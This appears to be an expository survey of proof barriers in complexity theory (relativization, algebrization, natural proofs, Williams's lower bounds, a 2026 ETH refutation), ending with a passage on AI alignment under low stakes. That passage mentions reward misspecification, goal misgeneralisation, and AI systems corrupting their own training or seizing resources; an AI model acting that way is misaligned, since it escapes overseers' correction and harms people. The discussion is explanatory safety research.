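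Some researchers went further and speculated that the axioms of set theory might not be enough to decide P versus NP. *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (Fortnow, 1994) says that most researchers had given up this view for lack of evidence. More believed that problems with conflicting oracles were out of reach. *Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, quotes John Hopcroft's 1984 remark that nobody had yet solved such a problem, which people generally took as evidence that the solutions were "beyond the current state of mathematics".

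A barrier is much stronger evidence about a method than a record of failed attempts. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, asks whether ten years of AI failing to solve a problem would let us conclude that known techniques are not enough. He thinks probably not, since AI may not find every connection between known ideas, and companies may stop trying. The two oracles, by contrast, rule out every relativizing proof, including those nobody has thought of.

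### Interactive proofs and arithmetization

Five years after Hopcroft's remark, four researchers solved a problem about interactive proofs that had seemed out of reach because of an oracle result. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, a polynomial-time program that can toss coins, that the answer to a problem is yes. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, but has only a small chance when the answer is no.

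A logical formula is unsatisfiable if no choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. A prover can show that a formula is satisfiable by sending values that make it true, but it is much harder to see how a prover could convince anyone that no such values exist. In 1986 Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle with which some problems of this type have no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same is true without an oracle. In 1989 Fortnow helped refute the conjecture, with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

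Their method, *arithmetization*, turns a formula into a polynomial. We write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace NOT a with 1 − a, a AND b with ab, and a OR b with a + b − ab. For example, (x OR y) AND NOT z becomes

p(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − z).

If we substitute 0s and 1s, p is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The sum of p over all eight combinations is therefore the number of combinations that make the formula true, which is 3. A formula is unsatisfiable if the sum is 0.

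The polynomial also has values at numbers with no logical meaning, such as x = 5. The verifier uses these values to check the sum without adding up all the terms. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum of p over the later variables. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. It then picks a random number for that variable, and the polynomial's value there becomes the next claim.

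| Claim | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | x = 5 |
| 6 | 5 − 4y | 5 + 1 = 6 | y = 7 |
| −23 | −23 + 23z | −23 + 0 = −23 | z = 2 |

The last polynomial equals 23 at z = 2. The verifier itself computes p(5, 7, 2) = (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 2) = 23, so it accepts.

If the prover had claimed a total of 4, then in the first round it would have had to replace x + 1 with a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2. The polynomials 2 and x + 1 are equal only at x = 1, so almost any random x leaves the prover with another false claim. This continues until the end, when the verifier calculates p itself and finds the error. In the real protocol, all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so the verifier has plenty of random numbers to choose from. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, but the verifier needs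 only 100 rounds.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to all of PSPACE, using the problem with "for every" and "there is" from the first oracle. "For every y" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a y" combines the same values by the rule for OR. Each of these operations can double the degree. The proof in the slides *Algebrization* (Comer and Duve, 2023) keeps the degree low by replacing powers such as x² with x, which doesn't change the values at 0 and 1. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best strategy by going through all possible conversations. So IP equals PSPACE, and the proof built on the 1989 result on unsatisfiable formulas.

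The proof does not relativize, because the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at points like (5, 7, 2). If the formula contains oracle queries, the polynomial must include a second polynomial that agrees with the oracle's answers at 0s and 1s. The oracle answers questions only about strings of 0s and 1s, and the second polynomial's values elsewhere can depend on all the answers. For example, the simplest such polynomial at (1/2, 1/2, …, 1/2) equals the average of the oracle's answers for all 2ⁿ strings of length n. Fortnow's 1994 paper shows that IP equals PSPACE again if the oracle also provides the second polynomial's values.

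Hartmanis and colleagues point out that this was not the first non-relativizing theorem. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved that a machine can solve more problems with a given amount of memory than with the same amount of time. There is an oracle with which it can solve the same problems with either. Their proof consists essentially of simulation and diagonalization, yet it does not relativize, because in one step a machine saves memory and is left without enough room to write down the longest oracle queries.

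### The next barrier

Arithmetization raised the hope of a proof that P and NP differ. Researchers combined it with other methods to prove some circuit lower bounds that overcame both relativization and natural proofs, a separate barrier for arguments about circuits. But in *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson showed that arithmetization would not be enough to separate P from NP.

Aaronson and Wigderson changed the test to allow for arithmetization. A low-degree extension of an oracle is a polynomial of low degree that agrees with the oracle's answers on strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose one kind of machine can solve every problem that a second kind can. This result algebrizes if, for every oracle, it still holds when the first kind has the extension and the second has only the oracle. A result that the first kind cannot solve every problem the second can algebrizes if, for every oracle,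 it still holds when the second kind has the extension and the first has only the oracle. IP = PSPACE algebrizes.

Neither answer to P versus NP algebrizes. With a PSPACE-complete oracle, guessing machines gain no advantage over ordinary ones, even if they can also query the oracle's extension, because a program with polynomial memory can calculate the extension's values by adding up the terms one at a time. This rules out an algebrizing proof that P and NP differ.

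To rule out an algebrizing proof that P and NP are equal, we need an oracle with a string that an ordinary program cannot find even with the extension. Suppose the program queries the extension at fewer than 2ⁿ points and gets 0 every time. A polynomial in n variables with no squares or higher powers has 2ⁿ coefficients, and requiring it to be 0 at a queried point gives one linear equation in them. There are fewer equations than coefficients, so some such polynomial is 0 at all the queried points but not 0 everywhere. It must be nonzero at some string w of 0s and 1s. Multiplying it by a polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other string, then rescaling the result to be 1 at w, gives an extension of an oracle that contains w and no other string of length n. The program cannot distinguish this oracle from an empty one, because all its queries still return 0.

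The definition of algebrization has drawbacks. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, note that two proofs with algebrizing conclusions might combine into a proof of something that does not algebrize. The definition also does not apply to most types of statement, and it gives no general way to tell whether a particular proof algebrizes. Their paper tries to fix these problems and strengthens the evidence for the barrier. Researchers still use the test, and Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, proved further limits of this kind for circuit lower bounds.

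### Are oracle results useful?

In *I Hate Oracle Results*, Lipton (2009) imagined receiving a paper that claims to prove that P and NP differ. In theory, he could reject it as soon as he saw that the proof relativizes, but he knew of no precise test for this. Set theorists, by contrast, can reject a supposed proof once they see that it uses only axioms from which the theorem cannot be proved.

Work on a partial answer began in 1992, when Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani proposed axioms for polynomial-time computation that imply exactly the statements about P that relativize. In *An axiomatic approach to algebrization* (2009), Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova added one axiom, roughly that a verifier for any NP problem can be written as an efficiently computable low-degree polynomial. Most results proved by arithmetization follow from the extended axioms, but many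 open questions can be neither proved nor disproved from them. To apply the test, we still have to translate a proof into the formal system.

Another objection is that oracles can mislead. Fortnow and Sipser's conjecture is one example. Charles Bennett and John Gill made a broader conjecture in 1981, proposing that any statement true with probability 1 for a random oracle is also true without an oracle. But IP differs from PSPACE with probability 1 for a random oracle, even though the two are equal without one. Fortnow argued that nobody should have believed the hypothesis, because a random oracle contains a great deal of information and one can design problems that exploit it.

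Hartmanis and colleagues also describe a difficulty with the oracle B. A guessing machine can make exponentially many different queries across its possible guesses, whereas an ordinary program makes only polynomially many. The separation might come from this difference in access rather than a difference in computing power. If guessing machines are limited to polynomially many queries across all their guesses, any oracle that separates P from NP would imply that P and NP differ without an oracle too.

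These are good reasons not to treat oracle results as predictions, but they do not affect the argument about proof methods. That argument needs only one oracle relative to which a proof's conclusion is false, however artificial the oracle is.

In *Oracle Results are Good For You* (Computational Complexity, 2009), Fortnow defends oracle results with the example of whether P = NP implies P = PSPACE. We can describe PSPACE using machines that alternate between "there is" and "for every", so a natural approach is to use P = NP to remove the alternations one at a time. An oracle built by Ker-I Ko shows that neither this approach nor any similar one can work. Each removal can raise the running time to a higher power, so the total stays polynomial for a fixed number of alternations but may not when the number grows with the input.

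Oracles have also led to positive results. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser tried to build an oracle relative to which a verifier gains power by keeping its coin tosses secret from the prover. They failed, but the attempt led them to a proof that secrecy makes no essential difference. Nisan found an interactive proof with several provers for a problem where a known oracle seemed to rule one out. Lund, Fortnow and Karloff knew that his argument must therefore contain a new technique, and they found it and adapted it to a single prover.

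Researchers disagreed about which part of the technique mattered. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani pointed to local checkability, the property that a computation can be checked by looking at small pieces of it. An oracle query breaks this because the answer depends on the whole query. Fortnow disagreed. He showed that local checkability survives if the checker can point to a long query instead of copying it out, and argued that the algebra was what failed to relativize. He and Impagliazzo debated the question at a conference in San Diego in 1993, though by his account in *The Great Oracle Debate of 1993* (Fortnow, 2009), they had agreed on so much beforehand that the debate was mild. He added that since then, nobody had proved a statement after someone else had published an oracle that contradicts it.

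### Oracle separations in 2026

Quantum computing shows how an oracle can be informative even when we already know the answer without one. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Every problem in BQP is in PSPACE and therefore has an interactive proof, but the prover in the known protocol needs far more power than a quantum computer. Researchers would like a protocol in which a quantum computer could prove its answers to an ordinary computer. Urmila Mahadev found such a protocol in 2018, but it depends on a cryptographic assumption.

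*A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, by Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (April 2026), proposed using relativization to measure progress on this problem. It gives a protocol that works with every oracle but requires more than one prover. The provers' answers describe the quantum state after each step of the computation, and the verifier spot-checks that neighbouring states match. An oracle query only changes the signs of some of the numbers in the state, so the verifier can check any one of them by querying the oracle once, without needing the oracle's extension.

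In September 2026, Bouland, Huang and colleagues showed in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* that one prover is not enough in general. They constructed an oracle with which some problem in BQP has no interactive proof. The oracle contains pairs of functions f and g, and the problem is to decide whether f is correlated with the Fourier transform of g or the functions are random. A quantum algorithm that makes one query answers yes with probability (1 + c)/2, where c is the correlation. With high probability, c is at least 1/4 for the correlated pairs and at most 1/16 for the random ones, so a few repetitions distinguish them.

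For the other half of the proof, Bouland and colleagues calculated the highest probability with which any prover could convince a given verifier, by averaging over the verifier's coin tosses and taking the maximum over the prover's replies, one message at a time. They replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation and showed that the resulting probability is almost the same, on average, for correlated and random pairs, with a gap that shrinks exponentially with n. They then built the oracle by diagonalization. The initial idea for the proof came from ChatGPT 6 Astra, and the researchers simplified and extended it.

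The calculation does not work for several provers who cannot communicate, because each prover's reply can depend only on the messages that prover has seen. Together with the April result, the new oracle gives the first separation between interactive proofs with one prover and with several. Fortnow asked for such a separation in his 1989 thesis, as he recalls in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026).

In November, Oral and Podder (2026), in *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, strengthened the result to hold even for quantum algorithms that never make an error. They fixed the correlation at exactly 1/2 or −1/2, so the probability p from the one-query algorithm is 3/4 or 1/4. With two more queries, a standard quantum technique changes p to p(3 − 4p)², which is 0 when p is 3/4 and 1 when p is 1/4.

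Because of these oracles, any protocol in which a single quantum computer proves its answers to an ordinary one without cryptographic assumptions must include a non-relativizing step. The oracles do not rule out such a protocol, but if every step of a proposed one would still work with an arbitrary oracle, the proposal contains an error.

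## Restricted circuits and the natural proofs barrier

After Baker, Gill and Solovay ruled out relativizing proofs, many complexity theorists turned from programs to circuits. Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, describe the new goal as showing that some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits. That would imply P and NP differ, and combinatorial arguments about gates need not relativize. Nobody could prove such a bound for general circuits, so researchers in the 1980s started with restricted circuits and hoped to lift the restrictions one at a time. They proved strong lower bounds for several restricted kinds. Razborov and Rudich then found that almost all of these proofs share a form, and that no proof of this form can establish the bound for general circuits if standard cryptography is secure.

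Almost every function of n yes-or-no inputs needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates. Each function has a truth table of 2ⁿ bits, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions, far more than there are small circuits. But this counting argument does not identify any particular hard function. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best proven bound for a specific function in P is about 3.5n gates. Even for functions in NP, nobody has proved a bound that grows faster than linearly in n.

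### Constant depth and random restrictions

A constant-depth circuit has a fixed number of layers, however many inputs it has. Its AND and OR gates can read any number of inputs, and negating an input doesn't count toward the circuit's size or depth. AC0 is the class of functions that such circuits compute with polynomially many gates. The standard test function is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1.

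A two-layer circuit needs a very large number of gates to compute parity. In an OR of ANDs, every AND has to read all the inputs, because flipping an input it didn't read would change the parity but not the AND. Each AND therefore accepts only one input string, so 100 inputs require 2⁹⁹ ANDs. Adding a third layer makes the circuit far smaller. We can split the inputs into ten groups of ten, write the parity of each group as an AND of 512 ORs, and combine the ten results with an OR of 512 ANDs. After we merge the two neighbouring layers of ANDs, the circuit has 10,753 gates.

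In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity. The main idea is a *random restriction*, which fixes most of the inputs to 0 or 1 at random and leaves the others free. Suppose each input stays free with probability 1/10 and otherwise becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. An AND gate that reads 20 inputs then has only about a six-in-a-million chance of receiving no 0. Wide gates at the bottom of the circuit therefore almost always become constant, and the gates that remain read few inputs.

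A further restriction usually lets us rewrite an OR of these narrow ANDs as an AND of narrow ORs. The rewritten gates are next to a layer of the same type, so we can merge the two layers into one. After enough rounds, fixing a few more inputs makes the whole circuit constant. Parity never becomes constant while an input is free, because flipping that input changes the answer, so the circuit did not compute parity.

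Johan Håstad made the rewriting step precise in 1986 with his switching lemma. It implies that a circuit with d layers needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n inputs, for some constant c > 0. The exponent is optimal up to a constant factor, since splitting the inputs into groups gives circuits of a similar size. With three layers, for example, both exponents are proportional to √n.

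For decades, nobody proved a larger bound of this kind for any explicit function. Chukhin (2026) reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that OpenAI recently proved one for three layers, using a function in P, and that others extended the result to every fixed depth. The best exponent at depth d is now proportional to (n log n)^(1/(d−1)). Chukhin also proved that constant-depth circuits for finding k mutual friends among n people need at least n^(ck) gates for some constant c > 0, even when k grows like a small power of n. Checking every group of k people takes at most about nᵏ gates, so constant-depth circuits can improve on exhaustive search only by a constant factor in the exponent.

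A strong enough bound for three-layer circuits would also yield a bound for much less restricted circuits. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026) cites Leslie Valiant's result that a three-layer bound above 2^(n/log log n) would imply a faster-than-linear bound for circuits whose depth grows with log n. The exponent in the current three-layer bound is about √(n log n), far below n/log log n.

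### Gates that count

The next step was to allow gates that count their inputs modulo a fixed number. Random restrictions don't help against a parity gate, because after some of its inputs are fixed, it still has to compute the parity of the others. In 1987 Razborov proved lower bounds for constant-depth circuits with parity gates, and Roman Smolensky extended them to gates that count modulo any prime power.

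Smolensky proved that small constant-depth circuits cannot compute parity, even with gates that count modulo 3. His proof uses polynomials over the field of three elements. We write −1 for true and 1 for false, so that parity is the product x₁x₂…xₙ. Every small constant-depth circuit with these gates agrees with some low-degree polynomial on almost all inputs. If such a circuit computed parity, then some polynomial p of low degree d would agree with parity on almost all inputs.

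Any function of the inputs can be written as a polynomial. Since every x² equals 1, a product of more than half of the variables equals x₁x₂…xₙ times the product of the missing variables. Replacing x₁x₂…xₙ with p gives a polynomial of degree at most n/2 + d that is still correct wherever p agrees with parity. Every function on those inputs would then have such a polynomial. But there are fewer of these polynomials than there are functions on those inputs, so p cannot exist.

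This argument needs a field, and no field has six elements. ACC0 is the class of functions with polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits that may also count modulo any fixed numbers, including 6. As late as 2010, nobody could rule out that such circuits solve every problem in NEXP, a class much larger than NP that consists of the problems a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time.

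### Monotone circuits

A monotone circuit has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Such circuits can compute Clique, because adding friendships to a network never destroys a group of mutual friends. In 1985 Razborov proved that monotone circuits for Clique need more than polynomial size, and Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana soon raised the bound to exponential size.

The proof uses two families of test networks. In the first, k people are all friends and there are no other friendships. In the second, the people are divided into k − 1 groups, and two people are friends exactly when they are in different groups. A network in the second family cannot contain k mutual friends, because two of them would have to share a group. Razborov replaced each gate with a crude approximation, an OR of a limited number of checks, each testing whether a particular small set of people are all friends. Each replacement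 introduces errors on only a few test networks, but the final approximation is wrong on many, so the circuit must have many gates.

This result would have separated P from NP if NOT gates could never save more than a polynomial factor on a monotone function, but they sometimes can. Razborov also proved that monotone circuits need more than polynomial size for perfect matching, the problem of deciding whether a group can be divided into pairs of friends. Jack Edmonds had found a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem in 1965, so general circuits of polynomial size can solve it.

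In 1988 Éva Tardos made the gap exponential. She used a quantity, due to László Lovász, that lies between the size of the largest clique and the number of colours needed to give friends different colours. A computer can approximate this quantity in polynomial time, which let Tardos build a monotone function in P that gives the same answers as Clique on both families of test networks. The lower-bound argument depends only on those answers, so it also applies to her function, even though the function is easy for general circuits. To extend to general circuits, the argument would therefore have to use some property of Clique that the test networks do not capture.

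NOT gates make little difference for slice functions, a class of monotone functions that Stuart Berkowitz considered in 1982. A slice function is 0 if fewer than m of its inputs are 1, and 1 if more than m are. Its value is left open only when exactly m inputs are 1, and then any given input is 0 exactly when at least m of the others are 1. Small monotone circuits can check that, so they can replace the NOT gates. A superpolynomial lower bound on monotone circuits for a suitable slice of Clique would therefore prove that P and NP differ. Razborov's argument does not give such a bound, because his test networks have very different numbers of friendships.

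### What makes a proof natural

To prove that a function is hard, we can look for a property that the function has and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich call a property *natural* if it, or some narrower property contained in it, meets two conditions:

- *Constructive*: given a function's truth table, an algorithm can decide whether the function has the property in time polynomial in the table's length. The table has 2ⁿ bits, so this allows time 2^(cn) for any constant c.
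- *Large*: at least a fraction 2^(−cn) of all functions of n inputs have the property, for some constant c.

The property must also be *useful* against polynomial-size circuits, meaning that for any constant k, every function with the property needs more than nᵏ gates once n is large enough. A proof is natural if it contains, more or less explicitly, the definition of a natural and useful property. For a weaker kind of circuit, the property must be useful against that kind instead.

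The parity proof meets these conditions for constant-depth circuits. It uses the property that fixing all but a certain number of inputs never makes the function constant.

1. It is useful because every small constant-depth circuit has a restriction that makes it constant.
2. It is constructive because there are fewer than 3ⁿ restrictions to try, which is less than the square of the table's length. For each restriction, the algorithm only has to check whether the relevant entries in the table are all equal.
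3. It is large because a random function almost always has it. For n = 100 and 10 free inputs, each restriction leaves 1,024 entries. The chance that any of the restrictions makes all its entries equal is below 10⁻²⁶⁷.

Smolensky's proof was harder to fit to the definition of a natural proof. The obvious property to use is that no low-degree polynomial approximates the function well, but nobody knew how to check this efficiently. Razborov and Rudich found a narrower property in his proof, which an algorithm can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. For every function f, either f or f XOR parity has this property, so at least half of all functions do.

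Razborov and Rudich showed that all the lower-bound proofs they examined for circuits with NOT gates were natural. Monotone bounds were an exception because largeness has no clear meaning without a workable definition of a random monotone function, and nobody had found one. The natural proofs barrier therefore does not explain why Razborov's monotone bound for Clique fails to transfer to circuits with NOT gates.

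Razborov and Rudich showed that a common approach cannot avoid the barrier by using a property that few functions have. This approach, used in many proofs about formulas (circuits that use each gate's output only once), assigns every function a number. Single variables and their negations get at most 1, and the AND or OR of two functions gets at most the sum of their numbers. The number is therefore a lower bound on formula size.

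Suppose a function f gets the number t. For any function g, we can write f as

(g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

If g is random, each of the four parts is a uniformly random function. If more than three quarters of all functions had numbers below t/4, some choice of g would give all four parts numbers below t/4, and f's number would be less than t. So at least a quarter of all functions have numbers of at least t/4. A method of this kind that proves one function hard also proves a large share of all functions nearly as hard.

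### How a natural proof would break cryptography

A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. Let G be a polynomial-time generator that stretches k bits to 2k bits. A circuit's *advantage* against G is the difference between its probability of answering yes on an output of G and its probability of answering yes on a random 2k-bit string. The *hardness* of G is the smallest number S for which some circuit with at most S gates has an advantage of at least 1/S.

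The barrier depends on the assumption that some generator has hardness at least 2^(k^ε) for some fixed ε > 0. When Razborov and Rudich wrote their paper, researchers believed that a standard generator based on discrete logarithms had hardness 2^(k^(1/3)).

Now suppose that someone has a natural property that is useful against polynomial-size circuits.

1. Split each output of G into a left half, G₀(x), and a right half, G₁(x).
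2. Use a method due to Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali to turn each seed x into a function of n bits. Start with x and read the input from left to right, applying G₀ for each 0 and G₁ for each 1. The answer is the first bit of the final string. For the input 011, we compute G₁(G₁(G₀(x))).
3. Let n be about k^δ for some small δ > 0. Since k is then a fixed power of n, the function has circuits of size polynomial in n. By usefulness, none of these functions has the property once n is large.
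4. By largeness, a truly random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−cn). By constructivity, a circuit of size 2^(O(n)) can check for it (O(n) means at most a constant times n). So this circuit distinguishes the functions made from G from random functions.
5. The function's values are at the ends of a binary tree that starts from x and has 2ⁿ − 1 branching points. Begin with a random function and change it into one made from G by applying G at one more branching point at a time. At some step, the circuit's probability of answering yes changes by at least 2^(−cn)/2ⁿ. The only difference at that step is whether one string of 2k bits is random or comes from G.
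6. We therefore have a circuit of size 2^(O(k^δ)) that distinguishes the outputs of G from random strings. If we choose δ smaller than ε, this contradicts the assumption.

With δ = 1/4, a seed of 100 million bits gives functions of 100 inputs. Trying every seed takes 2^(100,000,000) attempts, while checking the property takes (2^100)^c steps for some constant c.

Unlike relativization, this barrier depends on an assumption, which nobody can prove yet because it implies that P and NP differ. Razborov and Rudich needed no assumption for some restricted cases. They proved that no natural proof can show that discrete logarithms require circuits of exponential size. Such a proof would imply that the pseudorandom generator based on discrete logarithms is secure, but it would also provide a way to break that generator.

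They also proved that properties checkable by AC0 circuits cannot give the kind of bound Smolensky proved for circuits with parity gates, which explains why random restrictions were not enough. In June 2026, Loff and colleagues proved a similar barrier within constant depth. For circuits with d ≥ 7 layers, such properties cannot give a bound above 2^(n^(7/(d−5))). With 20 layers the limit is 2^(n^(7/15)), while Håstad's bound is about 2^(n^(1/19)). Loff and colleagues' pseudorandom functions depend on a version of the switching lemma, so they used Håstad's technique to prove limits on what it can achieve.

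Razborov and Rudich suggested that researchers check whether a property is natural before trying to build a proof on it. The check can be difficult, as Smolensky's proof shows, but it does not require a finished proof.

### Lower bounds from faster algorithms

*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) explains how Williams proved that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size ACC0 circuits. He derived the lower bound from an algorithm slightly faster than exhaustive search, instead of looking for a property of hard functions.

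The argument uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause is an OR of up to three variables or their negations, and a satisfying assignment must make every clause true. The proof works by contradiction:

1. By diagonalization, there is a problem that a guessing machine can solve in about 2ⁿ steps but that no guessing machine can solve much faster.
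2. For each input of length n, we can write the machine's computation as a 3-SAT formula with about 2ⁿ clauses. The formula is very regular, so a small circuit can produce any clause from its number.
3. Suppose every problem in NEXP has small circuits. A theorem of Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Avi Wigderson then implies that if the formula is satisfiable, some small circuit describes a satisfying assignment. Given a variable's number, the circuit outputs its value.
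4. A new guessing machine guesses this small circuit instead of the whole assignment. It joins three copies to the circuit that produces the clauses. The combined circuit takes a clause's number and answers yes if the assignment makes that clause false.
5. The assignment satisfies the formula exactly when the combined circuit never answers yes. Trying every clause number would take about 2ⁿ steps. A slightly faster algorithm for finding an input on which a circuit answers yes would let the new machine solve the original problem too quickly, contradicting step 1.

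Williams completed the proof by finding such an algorithm for ACC0 circuits. Earlier researchers had shown how to rewrite these circuits as a large collection of ANDs followed by a gate that depends only on how many of them are true. Williams used this form to evaluate a circuit on many inputs at once, which takes less time than evaluating it separately on each.

The first step uses diagonalization, which cannot separate P from NP by itself. Unlike diagonalization, the fast algorithm uses the internal structure of ACC0 circuits and would not work if they contained arbitrary oracle gates.

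The proof avoids largeness because it concerns circuits that describe satisfying assignments of particular formulas, and gives no test that a sizeable share of all functions would pass. Williams showed in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* that proving a lower bound for NEXP is equivalent to finding a constructive property that is useful against the circuits in question, so a proof of such a bound can avoid the barrier only by giving up largeness. Many researchers had expected constructivity to be the easier condition to avoid, since largeness seemed built into so many techniques.

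Williams may not have needed to avoid the natural proofs barrier for ACC0. Standard cryptographic assumptions are not known to provide pseudorandom functions in ACC0, so a natural proof may also be possible there. The advantage of his method is that the barrier gives no reason to expect it to work only for weak circuits. Williams had already shown that a modest improvement on exhaustive search for general polynomial-size circuits would give a lower bound for them too, so extending the result now depends on finding better algorithms.

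### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Researchers used it to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. On October 26, 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic independently released another.

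In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to a polynomial factor. For large enough n, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, and it works for clauses of any fixed length. But *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this family gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

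The refutation removed the basis for many conditional lower bounds, but it also led to an unconditional lower bound through Williams's route. Chukhin and colleagues describe it as the first faster-than-linear circuit bound for Eᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) with an oracle for an NP problem. By this bound, some problem in the class needs at least a constant times n√log n gates for infinitely many input lengths n.

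Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, set out the calculation. A circuit with s gates translates into a 3-SAT formula with roughly one variable per gate, and the algorithm takes time 2^(O(s/√log s)) on formulas of this kind. This is fast enough for Williams's argument only if s is at most a small constant times n√log n, so the lower bound can be no larger than that. For circuits with n² gates, the new algorithm is slower than exhaustive search. Wu and Wang also proved a slightly weaker bound for circuits whose AND and OR gates can read any number of inputs.

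### Does the barrier's assumption still hold?

The natural proofs barrier does not depend on ETH. It requires some generator with hardness 2^(k^ε) for some ε > 0, however small, so it would still hold if there were algorithms much faster than those of October.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) compares ETH with weaker hypotheses. One is the satisfiability hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The paper proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the statement in the second row below, and that many lower bounds based on ETH still follow from it with a slightly smaller exponent.

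| Hypothesis | Statement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | False |
| Satisfiability hypothesis | No algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0 | Open |
| Positive power index | 3-SAT needs time 2^(n^c) for some c > 0 | Open |
| Natural proofs assumption | Some generator has hardness 2^(k^ε) for some ε > 0 | Open |

The last hypothesis implies the third. We can attack a generator by testing whether a given string of 2k bits is one of its outputs. A random string almost never is, because there are at most 2ᵏ outputs among 2²ᵏ strings. If the generator's circuit has k^a gates, we can write the test as a 3-SAT formula with about k^a variables. If 3-SAT could be solved in time 2^(n^c) for every c > 0, the test would take time 2^(k^(ac)), and we could choose c so that ac is smaller than ε.

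The October algorithms are much slower than this. Suppose a generator has a seed of 1,000 bits and a circuit of a million gates. Trying every seed takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. If we ignore constant factors, the new running time for a million variables is about 2^(967,000), so the attack is far slower than exhaustive search. Even if the circuit has a constant number of gates per seed bit, the exponent is larger than k^0.99 for long seeds. The algorithms therefore do not contradict the assumption for any ε below 1.

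Fortnow also notes that the new algorithm does not improve on the best known ones for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. To solve every NP problem in subexponential time this way, we would need a 3-SAT algorithm that takes only 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. An algorithm that fast would also break every pseudorandom generator of the kind the barrier depends on.

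The assumption that secure generators exist could still fail even if the satisfiability hypothesis is true. ETH and the satisfiability hypothesis concern the hardest formulas, whereas breaking a generator means distinguishing its typical outputs from random strings, which might be easier. But breaking one generator would not remove the barrier, because the barrier requires only one secure generator. For example, a quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms efficiently, but the assumption concerns ordinary circuits and does not require a generator based on discrete logarithms.

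## Alignment with low stakes or unlimited computation

The alignment problem is hard partly because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring the system's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise its score. The objective may reward the wrong thing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a content recommender that should benefit its users but is scored on the time they spend on the platform, so it can do well by making them angry or addicted. The system may also learn something other than what its developers intended. One agent was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to move right rather than to find the coin, and the difference showed only when the coin was moved.

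Nobody has solved the alignment problem in general, so researchers work on restricted versions. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky each proposed one and argued for starting with it. Christiano's version assumes that no single decision can do much harm, and Yudkowsky's assumes unlimited computing power.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Sorting customers' emails is usually low-stakes, because a misfiled email does little harm and the developers can retrain the system on its mistakes. The definition also rules out situations where AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources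 from people, because retraining would then come too late.

Formally, suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the value of the outcome if all later decisions are good. Let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to at most a constant times ρk√T.

Suppose a mistake costs at most $10 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the limit on total losses over a million decisions is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. For 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. If one decision could cost a trillion dollars, the limit would be so high that it would be meaningless.

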